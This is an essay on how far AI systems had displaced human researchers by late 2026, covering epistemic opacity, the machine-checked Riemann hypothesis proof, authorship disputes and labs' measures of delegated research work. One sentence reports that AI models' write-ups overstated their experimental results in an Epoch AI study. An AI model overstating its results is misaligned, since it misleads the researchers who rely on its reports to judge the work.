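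Boesch, in *More-than-human science*, an essay for the online magazine Aeon, treats the automated scenario as another step in a long trend. Scientists have always needed instruments to observe what their senses cannot detect. Mathematicians such as Katherine Johnson did calculations for the first American space flights, but by the Moon landings, less than a decade later, computers did most of this work. Simulations later helped physicists discover the Higgs boson by showing what to look for in the debris of particle collisions. Through all of this, Boesch writes, people "still call the shots".

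The hybrid scenario ranges from a chemist with a pocket calculator, who does nearly all the work, to the committee in the earlier example, which picks the research questions for machines and does almost none. People could therefore lose most of their part in producing knowledge long before the automated scenario began.

Humphreys's scenarios can also coexist. In *Postsingular Science*, Knar (2025) expects humans to keep a role in science after the singularity by forming a single cognitive system with superintelligent machines, while autonomous research systems work around the clock without people.

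Boesch adds that automated science might follow interests that human scientists have no incentive to pursue, and might discover things that human brains cannot understand. Either could happen without the other. Machines could catalogue beetles that no person cares about, and any biologist could still understand the catalogue. They could also answer a question that people had asked for centuries, in terms that no person could follow.

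### Epistemic opacity

Humphreys calls the difficulty of following a computer's work epistemic opacity. In his 2009 paper, he defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know every part of it that bears on what they can learn from it. The process is essentially opaque if a being of that kind could never know all of those parts.

A weather simulation might perform a trillion calculations. Someone who checked one every second would need almost 32,000 years to check them all. Each calculation is easy to follow, but no human could follow all of them, so the simulation is essentially opaque to any one person.

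A long proof can be opaque for the same reason. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and its model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. As Pagel describes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026), Alpöge posted a four-page announcement and a formal proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Someone reading a line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would take about 16 years to finish the proof.

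A thousand readers could divide the proof's lines among themselves and finish in six days, but each would know only a thousandth of it, and perhaps nobody would see how the parts fitted together. The proof could also become less opaque over time. If someone shortened it to 100,000 lines, one person could read it in about five weeks.

People can understand a result even when the work that produced it is opaque to them. A forecaster can understand that rain is coming because a front is approaching, without knowing each calculation behind the forecast. It is also possible to inspect every step of the work and still not understand it. A chess player could check every move in a computer's analysis of an endgame without seeing a plan in it or understanding why it worked.

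### Walker's case that science is more than a method

The physicist and astrobiologist Sara Imari Walker thinks that AI will change science but will certainly not replace scientists. Walker, in *The Death Of The Scientist*, an essay in the magazine Noema, accepts that automation would seem inevitable if science were only a method of observing, forming hypotheses, testing and analysing. AI can already do many of those steps with guidance. The argument that science is something more runs roughly as follows:

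1. No single method explains how scientists make discoveries. They often work out the method afterwards.
2. An idea becomes scientific knowledge only when different minds can share it. Nobody can pass on the experience of seeing red, but anyone can learn Newton's formula F = ma.
3. Sometimes the shared concepts fail, and scientists have to create new ones and persuade each other to adopt them.
4. Current AI works only within the concepts that people give it, so it can refine a theory but cannot make this kind of change.

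Walker's main examples come from the study of gravity. Astronomers who followed Ptolemy added small circles to the paths of the planets to make their predictions more accurate. Newton's theory replaced that model because it explained more, showing that the same force acts on planets and falling objects. Einstein later took seven years to develop his general theory after realizing that physics had to go beyond special relativity, partly because he found it hard to give up the idea that coordinates directly measure distances and times.

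These examples show that scientists want more than good predictions. Walker says AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins but does not explain the physics of how they fold. Biologists still have more to discover about folding, even though a machine can predict the final structure.

The requirement that knowledge be shareable does less to protect scientists from displacement. Walker writes that "any mind or machine can interpret and apply" Newton's formula. If so, machines could share theories with each other. If AI systems checked one another's observations, argued about theories and kept the best ones, they would have the social side of science that Walker describes without involving people.

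Walker calls the creation of new concepts "so far, uniquely human", and Klainerman also doubts whether machines could have invented calculus. But a limit on current systems cannot justify certainty about future ones. To show that AI will never replace scientists, Walker needs to explain why no machine could create concepts.

The essay draws on the theory of computation, citing the physicist David Deutsch's view that people can understand anything a computer can. His reason is that brains and computers are both universal, meaning that each can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. If he is right, people could in principle understand any theory, though they might need a million years to work through one. Universality also counts against Walker's conclusion, because a computer could then carry out whatever computations take place in a scientist's brain. Walker replies that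 individual human minds are not limited to what is computable, but gives no evidence for this, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that brains and computers have equal powers.

Walker also cites the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no optimization method beats every other on average across all possible problems. But to replace scientists, AI would only have to outperform them on the problems science faces, which are a tiny part of all possible problems.

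The essay takes its title from Roland Barthes's "The Death of the Author", which argued that a text's meaning does not depend on what its author intended. Walker says that AI's output is already "dead" because no one struggled to give it meaning. But if readers create the meaning, as Barthes thought, they can do so for a machine's theory as well as for a person's, so it matters less where a theory came from.

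Walker's case is strongest on which theories a society chooses to accept. People could still make that choice even if machines proposed every theory, and making it would be a real part of research. They would keep that role only if they could understand the proposals well enough to choose among them.

### Whether solving problems is the aim of mathematics

Mathematics is a good test case for these views because a computer can check a formal proof completely. Even after it has done so, people may still not understand why the theorem is true.

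On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields. They object that companies treat such problems as a benchmark, whereas for mathematicians solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until a student could learn them from a textbook. A machine can supply a solution without the new ideas or the discussion and simplification that followed, and the medallists fear that a flood of results may destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

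One of them, Peter Scholze, had made the same point in June, saying that the goal of mathematical research "is human understanding of mathematics" (quoted in Leiden University, 2026). *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) connects this view with William Thurston, who won the medal in 1982 and thought mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding, rather than how they prove theorems.

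Timothy Gowers, another winner of the medal, agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11 by studying the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the gaps between those are always 6. He noticed that repeating this process with nth powers always leads to a constant, n!, which is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. This helped him understand polynomials when he studied them later, though it did not prove the theorem.

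Gowers nevertheless did not sign, because he does not think that understanding is every mathematician's main goal. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, but others, including Gowers, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so. If someone just wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, a machine's proof would achieve their goal.

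*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) adds two more replies. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians already use theorems they have not fully digested. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, took decades and fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but finds it strange to blame machines for producing results efficiently when universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish.

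The medallists' argument is about what mathematics is for, and it does not settle what knowledge is. An unread proof could be knowledge and still be a poor substitute for what mathematicians want. Doğan himself contrasts "knowing that a theorem is true" with understanding why, which implies that people can know without understanding. That seems right, since anyone who trusts the computer check knows that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but hardly any of them could explain why.

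If so, machines could take over discovering new truths while people kept the work of understanding them. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect something like this. They want mathematicians to stop competing with machines to produce theorems and to concentrate on judgement, interpretation and communication. András Juhász of Oxford, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), would welcome discoveries from either people or machines, as long as people keep their ability to understand and explore the subject.

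People who interpreted and explained machine-made proofs would still be doing part of the work of research, but that part need not be done by people. The medallists write that without willing mathematicians, ideas from AI "would never become fully alive". This is true only while machines cannot also simplify and explain those ideas. If an AI system proved a theorem, found a simpler proof and wrote a clear textbook about it, people would only have to learn the result.

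### Who counts as the author

One might measure displacement by who signs research papers. In 2026, mathematicians and AI companies disagreed about who should sign them. A working group of mathematicians and other scholars published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* that June, and the International Mathematical Union endorses it. The declaration reserves credit for humans. It asks mathematicians to "affirm the humanity of authorship" and to take sole responsibility for the correctness of their papers, even when they have used automated tools.

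OpenAI had instead listed only "OpenAI" as author on its paper about a problem concerning distances between points, which Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) discusses. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the result was the whole company's achievement and that nobody should single out the people who had prompted the model and checked the proof. Some mathematicians worry that companies will claim credit that belongs to people. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column describes an open letter against a planned contest at the California Institute of Technology, in which students would use AI to work on open problems. The signatories feared that "AI companies will take credit for the effort of talented undergrads".

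Most publishers do not allow AI authors. The blog Computational Complexity explains that they follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. That is a sensible rule for deciding who is responsible for mistakes, but it does not identify who made the discovery. Someone could ask a model for a proof, submit it unread and accept the blame for any error without having contributed any ideas.

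In Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, Michael Harris, who helped to draft the Leiden Declaration, calls its position on human authorship a political statement. He does not claim that the position follows from the meaning of the word "author". He was answering mathematicians who had declined to sign the declaration because they thought an AI system should sometimes get the credit for a valid proof.

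Physicists settled similar questions about authorship by policy long before AI could do research. Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really* describes a detector project at Stanford whose council decided in 1988, years before the first measurements, that every physicist on the project would be an author of its physics papers. Engineers would be listed only on the first paper. Such a list shows who belonged to the project, but not who had which idea.

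Author lists are therefore poor evidence of displacement. If everyone followed the Leiden Declaration, machines could do all the research and every paper would still have only human authors. Acknowledgements may be more informative. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that 6% of new mathematics papers that month credited AI with a substantial research contribution. But acknowledgements also depend on what people choose to disclose.

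### What is new when nobody can follow a result

Scientists already depend on many things they cannot explain. The table compares some of them with a proof that a computer has checked but nobody has read.

| What a researcher relies on | Who understands it | How others can check it |
|---|---|---|
| A thermometer | Its makers, and many physicists | Compare it with other thermometers |
| A large simulation | Programmers know the rules, but nobody follows every step | Compare its results with observations |
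| Another expert's theorem | The expert and some colleagues | Read the proof |
| An unread, computer-checked proof | People understand the checking program, but not the proof | Run a different checking program |

Nguyen is right that mathematicians use theorems whose proofs they have not understood, but normally someone else has understood them. No one person can absorb the whole classification of finite simple groups, but the people who wrote each part understood its arguments. An unread machine proof may contain arguments that no one has ever understood.

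The proof can still be reliable, because the part of Lean that checks each step is small enough for specialists to study, and it applies the same rules to a proof of 17 million lines as to one of ten. Errors are more likely to arise in translating ordinary mathematics into code, a risk the Leiden Declaration warns about. Suppose someone defined prime numbers incorrectly, so that no number met the definition. The computer would then accept any claim about all primes, because no prime could contradict it. People can avoid such mistakes without following the proof, but they have to understand the definitions and the statement of the theorem.

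People have also long known that some things are true without knowing why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. They knew it worked because they had seen its effects on patients. An unread proof is different because a complete argument already exists, but people lack the time or ability to understand it.

One such proof does not displace anyone from the rest of mathematics. Mathematicians have understood what the Riemann hypothesis says for more than a century, so they can use the result and decide what to ask next. That would change if machines invented new concepts to prove one theorem, proved a second theorem about those concepts, and based a third on concepts from the second. People might be unable to understand what the third theorem was about, and so unable to check whether its definitions were right, judge whether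 it mattered or choose the next question.

Suppose machines carried out every stage of research and no person understood the results. If a checked result is enough for knowledge, machines would be producing knowledge without people, as the displacement condition requires. If knowledge needs a person who understands it, nobody would be producing any, and the condition would fail even though machines had taken over all the work. Defenders of the displacement condition therefore have good reason not to require human understanding.

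## How far AI has displaced humans from research by late 2026

Machines had not taken over every stage of research by early December 2026. They had gone furthest in finding and checking proofs and in writing code. People still chose most of the questions and judged which results mattered.

### Choosing questions

People posed the famous questions that AI answered in 2026. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. The Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, has been on a list of seven prize problems since 2000. Klainerman says OpenAI announced an AI solution to it on 8 September, reportedly produced by as many as 10,000 agents.

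Klainerman also disputes a prediction that people will lose this role. In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, told the International Congress of Mathematicians that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and would propose new conjectures and definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible and argues that AI's proofs of existing conjectures do not justify it. He is right that these proofs are weak evidence that AI will be able to invent new conjectures, but they are not evidence that it will fail to do so.

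Claude had already done a little of this work. In August, Anthropic described how Claude was asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but proved a different result about the zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. Claude offered to write up the result as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. People had chosen the area, but Claude had judged an unplanned result worth reporting.

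AI companies leave even less of the choice of research to machines. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's staff still chose what to work on, which ideas and findings to follow up, and when to scale up, pause or release a system. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, most of the work of OpenAI's agents was coding, running evaluations, fixing infrastructure and monitoring experiments, and only a small part was high-level planning.

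### Forming ideas

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis began with human guidance. Levent Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and steered Claude towards a similar situation in the full problem. Claude then took the lead. For example, it proposed repeating an operation called a theta lift about √X times when estimating a sum over primes up to X, or about a thousand times for primes up to a million. Some of the later steps were in areas where Alpöge had little expertise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

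Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so this account calls for some caution. But Alpöge is also a mathematician who had wanted to solve this problem since childhood, and so had a strong reason to claim more of the credit.

People contributed less to a result about 3-SAT, a basic problem in computer science. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that every method's worst-case running time grows exponentially, with an exponent at least proportional to n. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it with methods whose exponent grows more slowly than n. If the exponent grew like the square root of n, for example, four times as many variables would only double it.

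Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. This is the clearest 2026 case of a machine forming a major idea alone. The model did only one stage of the work, since computer scientists had stated the exponential time hypothesis long before and knew that refuting it would matter.

In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture using a research system that ran on a non-public Anthropic model. The system found the proof in less than three days, though people had again supplied the question. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, in The Quantum Insider, explains that for yes-or-no questions, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot manage with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer.

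AI did worse when it had to invent a method for training AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October, Epoch AI had two models try to match a recent training method designed by humans, which they had not seen, with thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about originality.

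The models' write-ups also overstated their results. This may help explain why AI has done better in mathematics, where Lean immediately rejects a proof with a faulty step. An overstated experimental result may go unnoticed until another researcher repeats the experiment.

According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI researchers interviewed by the company credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about the first stage of training. They still complained about the agents' research judgement, but one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

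It can be hard to establish who supplied an idea. In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted to edit genes. Their combined running time was about 20,000 hours, roughly as long as one person works in ten years. But Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

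Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people had guided the search. Anthropic told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them. Even if both statements are true, they do not show how much Anthropic's own staff guided the agents. In early October nobody knew what the enzyme system did, so much of the biology remained to be done.

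### Testing ideas and writing code

OpenAI published a second report on *Research acceleration* on 18 November, with the subtitle *The jagged frontier*. The company sorted the tasks that its researchers had delegated to agents by how long a person would need for them. It then estimated how often the agents finished without anyone stepping in:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
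|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) puts coding agents' estimated success rate from August to mid-October at 79% for watching training runs for problems, but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Part of the rise since March may come from people learning what to delegate, as OpenAI warned. If a researcher gives agents equal numbers of monitoring and coding tasks, the agents succeed 52% of the time at the rates above. If the researcher switches to three monitoring tasks for every coding task, the success rate rises to about 66%, even though the agents haven't improved.

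Anthropic instead measures the share of all its AI research and development in which Claude takes part. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this measure as a way for the public to follow how far AI is building its own successors. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news story, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents and grouped them into categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

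In August, Claude led 26% of the work that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous. Claude's ratings of its own role could be wrong in either direction, so the lack of fully autonomous work is more informative than the exact 26%. A company that wanted to exaggerate Claude's independence could have reported at least a few fully autonomous tasks.

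Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Both can be true because people can decide what the code should do while AI writes most of the lines.

In the other sciences, the best evidence is *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, published in September by Codreanu and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, about a sixth of a 40-hour week, and nearly half said they used it every day. The time savings are the scientists' own estimates, and Google, which helped produce the study, sells AI.

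Even so, the scientists' answers to one question suggest that their work was shifting to later stages of research rather than disappearing. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, later ones such as testing and checking become the bottleneck.

### Checking results

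In mathematics, machines can do most of the checking. The day after Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its main library, declared their "full confidence" in it (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. It had four parts:

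- Lean compiled all 175,187 files.
- A search for hidden assumptions found only Lean's three standard axioms.
- Lean's kernel, the small program that has the final say on every step, went through all the files again.
- A second kernel, which other programmers had written independently, checked the nearly 1.5 million declarations on which the theorems depend.

Rubinstein ran the check with Claude Code, so an AI system helped check the work of a related one. The kernels are ordinary programs, and anyone can repeat the check with Rubinstein's scripts, so the AI's involvement matters less than it might seem. Rubinstein also explains why the theorems, as written in Lean, express the Riemann hypothesis, a correspondence that no kernel can check.

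Claude has also taken over much of the work of turning human proofs into a form that a computer can check. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took experts months to verify. Mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London began a project in 2024 to formalize it in Lean. According to Anthropic, Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days, "working largely autonomously", after company researcher Tianyi Peng gave it the task. Claude relied on Wiles's proof and on methods that others had spent years preparing.

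Errors can be harder to catch in results that lack a complete formal proof. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, many with formal proofs. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, the company withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. Someone still had to find the mistakes, though they affected only a small fraction of the release.

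### Understanding and explaining results

People had understood some of the new proofs by early December, but not all. Scott Aaronson, one of the two namesakes of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, wrote in November that human experts had gone through its proof and understood it. Researchers posted simpler proofs of the 3-SAT result within days, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Even if some of them had help from AI, they could work with the idea almost immediately.

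The Riemann proof is much harder to follow. Alpöge posted no readable paper with it and admitted not having mastered the surrounding mathematics yet. Landymore reports that Alpöge put the written version at 60,000 pages, much of it probably unnecessary, and called an earlier figure of more than 250,000 pages a joke.

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau posted a shorter version that he produced with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic. It proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. At the earlier reading speed, one person would finish it in under a month instead of 16 years. However, the compact lines may take longer to understand, and a more readable edition has 300,000 lines.

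A shorter formal proof still does not explain the result. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a 265-page guide in the language of ordinary number theory. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, but reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Readers must rely on Lean for the missing parts. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2 December 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but also leaves out the proof of a central bound.

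Mathematicians are trying to close these gaps. On 1 December hundreds of them crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge for the number theorist Jack Thorne's talk on the proof, which Plus Maths covers in *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Two weeks is too short to show that people cannot understand a proof. Experts took months to verify Wiles's proof, which a person had written for other people to read.

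### Why success on single tasks does not make people unnecessary

OpenAI's figure of 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so it is not the share of all their work that agents could do. If researchers delegated 40 of every 100 tasks and agents finished half of those, people would still have worked on the other 80.

Tasks also depend on each other. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks, each of which builds on the last, and that success on one does not affect the chance of success on the next:

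| Success rate on each task | Chance of finishing all ten without help |
|---|---|
| 46% | 0.04% |
| 79% | 9% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

This overstates the difficulty if agents can notice a failure and try again, but noticing failures is part of the work. eWeek reports that in OpenAI's earlier figures, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. A person who steps in for two minutes at the right moment may determine whether such a task succeeds.

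A research project can also fail even if every task in it succeeds. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which appeared in July, by giving agents two research questions whose answers the original authors had not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, and newer models might do better. The experiment is still more relevant to displacement than a success rate on separate tasks, because the agents had to decide what would count as an answer.

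More activity by agents does not always lead to more research either. Grendel1209 pointed out on LessWrong (*Grendel1209's Shortform*, 2026) that OpenAI researchers' use of coding tools had risen about tenfold since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Computing power for experiments may be the limit, as in Epoch AI's objection to simple models of an intelligence explosion. If so, replacing the remaining people with agents would not speed up research much, but that would not show that the agents could manage alone.

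A laboratory's overall pace is better evidence than its agents' activity. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check this judgement, because METR did not run a controlled experiment and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

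Even if it is correct, it suggests that people and Claude were working together. If Claude's 26% of the work had taken people no time and nothing else had changed, the same staff could have worked at most 1.35 times as fast. A larger speed-up from AI would have to come partly from work that people still led or shared.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings as a sign that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, although he calls this a naive extrapolation. Grendel1209 thinks OpenAI's data should lower confidence in METR's conclusions, because OpenAI's models are not far behind and its data should show a similar acceleration. Google DeepMind also reported no significant speed-up in October. However, in an interview that appeared on 29 November, Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement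 a major factor in the company's recent gains.

The most direct test would be to remove the people from a laboratory for a few months and see whether its research slowed down. OpenAI asked 101 of its people a hypothetical question about losing the agents. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents for three months. This suggests the agents are very useful, but it doesn't show how research would go without people, because 60% of the team would remain.

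### Grades of displacement in late 2026

People had lost their place in particular pieces of research by early December 2026, but not in a whole field or company. The clearest cases differ in the kind of displacement:

| Grade | Closest case | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible share | Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Found the original proof, developed the methods and set the task |
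| Not needed | Checking each step of a Lean proof | Ran the programs and made sure that the theorem said what it should |
| No part | Finding the core of Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm | Posed the question and posted simpler proofs of the result |
| Unable to follow | The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so far | Shortened it and began to explain it, with AI's help |

The last case may be temporary. The middle two are more likely to last, because people have little reason to resume checking millions of steps by hand, and a machine that has found one major algorithm on its own can presumably find others.

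Companies are not forecasting that AI will soon do research without people. OpenAI had aimed to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reports that Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, later described a more modest goal, for AI to do "a significant fraction of our research" by then, working with human researchers. The change could reflect technical difficulty or a decision to keep people involved. If OpenAI keeps people involved by choice, they could remain even after they are no longer needed.

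People may also leave research before it can do without them. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, which they published in late October. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI's mass release on 6 October, and all before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

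The survey measures expectations, not actual departures, and those most worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. But if many young mathematicians do leave, fewer people will be left to understand and explain what machines prove, whether or not machines can do that work yet.
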